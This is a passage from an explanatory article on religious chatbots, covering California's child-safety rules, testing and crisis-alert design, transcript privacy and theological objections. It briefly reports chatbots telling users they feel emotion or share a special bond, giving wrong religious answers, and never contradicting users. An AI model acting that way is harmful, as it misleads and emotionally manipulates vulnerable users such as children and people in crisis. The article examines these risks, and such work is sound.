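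California has since enacted stricter rules for children, known as Adam's Law. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that they replace the parts of SB 243 on minors and take effect in January 2027, though most duties start that July. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, can feel emotion, or understands the child through a special relationship.

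It would be hard for a chatbot that plays Jesus to avoid claiming emotion and special understanding, since "I love you, and I know your heart" is an ordinary line for the character. An operator might have to keep children from using the chatbot or stop it from speaking as Jesus in the first person.

Adam's Law also requires independent child safety audits, with the first due by January 2029 for services already available. But none of the laws described here require a person to read a chatbot's religious advice or check it against any church's teaching.

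### What an operator can do

An operator can limit the chatbot to approved sources. reformiert (2026) describes a prototype by the AI specialist Spiro Mavrias that uses only the church law of Zurich and gives references with every answer. A user who asks who may vote in a parish election can then check the rule. References help much less when someone asks why her son died. An approved library also does not guarantee correct answers, since Father Justin had such a library and still gave wrong ones.

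A chatbot could also ask questions instead of giving guidance. One design in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) responds to a user's written prayer with prompts such as "What prompted those feelings?" The chatbot then makes fewer claims that could be false, but its choice of question can still steer people. Another of the design's sample prompts, "How could you improve the situation?", could suggest to a woman whose husband beats her that she is responsible for stopping the violence.

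Before release, testers can run seeded tests in which they play users in trouble, such as a battered wife, a boy who thinks God hates him for being gay, and a man who wants absolution. Scripts should run for many exchanges, because a chatbot that answers the first question well may answer badly after an hour.

Some conversations need a person to step in immediately. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a month, of which 50 involve a risk of suicide. If software flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will raise about 244 alerts a month, or eight a day. A small on-call team could handle that, although about 200 of the alerts would be false and the software would miss five of the 50 conversations that involve a risk of suicide. A church without such a team can at least display a crisis number, but it should not imply that somebody is monitoring the conversations.

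Referring users to clergy takes almost no effort. Costello described the Catholic Answers app as a way to prepare for a discussion with a priest. But a line after every reply telling users to consult their pastor may have as little effect as the word "Verify" had on Skitka's students. It is better to give a person's name and telephone number when the conversation calls for it. A user whose complaint is about the pastor needs a referral elsewhere.

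### Transcripts and confidentiality

Reading a sample of transcripts would show an operator how the chatbot behaves with real users, but it would also let strangers read what those users had told God, or a character playing God. A chatbot's log lacks the protection of Catholic confession, whose contents a priest may never reveal. The operator's staff and perhaps its suppliers can read the log, and a court could probably demand it.

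Christian reports that Father Justin's users had to supply an email address and a mobile number. Check told her that staff reviewing the log had discovered that one person who made the app err had "a substantial background in AI". Staff had a legitimate purpose, since they were looking for the cause of a fault. But a user who had taken the simulated confession seriously would hardly have expected staff to read it and find out about her background.

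A conversation about guilt can easily reveal a user's religious belief, health and sex life, all of which fall under the GDPR's stricter rules on special category data. The operator generally needs explicit consent, so it should tell users before they start typing that staff may read their words. An exception lets religious non-profits process data about members and people in regular contact with them, provided they apply safeguards and get consent before disclosing the data outside the organisation. That exception would not cover a commercial app, or a stranger who visits a church's website once.

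Removing names does not always make a transcript anonymous. In a village, the sentence "I play the organ here and I'm in love with the vicar" is enough to identify the writer.

Protecting privacy can also lead to worse replies. Haslbauer and colleagues tried to protect visitors' data by using smaller models that they could run themselves, but they were dissatisfied with the content of the answers and chose OpenAI's model instead.

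Random sampling would expose many private conversations for each dangerous reply it found. Suppose 10 of a month's 10,000 conversations contain a dangerous reply. A reviewer who reads 200 at random, at five minutes each, would spend about 17 hours and have only an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to read about 2,600 conversations.

Recording conversations also achieves little if nobody has time to study them. About a year after the Lucerne installation closed, Haslbauer and colleagues had still not fully analysed its 900 transcripts.

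An operator would do better to rely mainly on invented conversations, which take testers' time but expose nobody's secrets. It could read real ones when users have agreed or reported a reply, and when software detects a possible crisis, provided users know about this in advance. This approach will miss some faults, because people with the most shameful problems will probably refuse consent and a user who believes a false answer won't report it. Reading a small random sample of conversations from consenting users is still worthwhile for finding common faults, such as repeatedly offering blessings the chatbot has no authority to give.

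Anonymity also makes it harder to respond to a crisis, because an operator that doesn't know who is talking about suicide can't send help. In Lucerne, someone could walk over to the confessional. An online service has to decide beforehand whether to collect contact details for emergencies, and some people will stay away if it does.

### Should a machine give such counsel at all?

Supporters say chatbots can help people who would otherwise talk to nobody. Schmid told blue News that a chatbot could be a first step for someone too ashamed to approach a pastor. Catholic Answers takes about eight questions a day on its radio show, and Sorensen told The Pillar that it could not afford enough people to answer the rest. Many users may therefore have to choose between a mediocre answer and none. The USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* (2024) quotes Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome, who urged Catholics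 to remember that people misuse technology but also to trust that they can use it well.

The theologian Thomas Schlag objects in *Religiöse Chatbots boomen* that chatbots do not contradict their users and that people lose the community of other believers. Even perfect replies would not replace that community, but designers can try to make chatbots challenge their users, though with difficulty. The Lucerne instructions required the AI Jesus to challenge visitors who were seeking growth, and participants in an early trial of 18 people had wanted to be challenged more.

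Theologians disagree about whether a counsellor has to be human. Haslbauer and colleagues cite Eric Stoddart, who rejects AI in pastoral care because it lacks the experience that comes with a mortal body. They also cite Andrew Proudfoot, who thinks AI does not strictly need a body or a human life to assist in such care. The answer may depend on what the user wants. Software can explain what a funeral service involves, but someone who is dying may want to talk to a person who is also mortal.

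Supporters and critics could at least find out whether chatbots lead people towards other people or away from them. The evidence from Lucerne is mixed. Many visitors wanted to talk further after leaving the confessional, and the theologian was often there to talk with them. A few kept coming back to the AI Jesus and often seemed to be looking for connection.

Mavrias thinks that pastoral conversations should stay between people, but he has built a chatbot that clergy can use to practise them. If the chatbot gives an absurd reply, a trained pastor sees it, and no parishioner acts on it.
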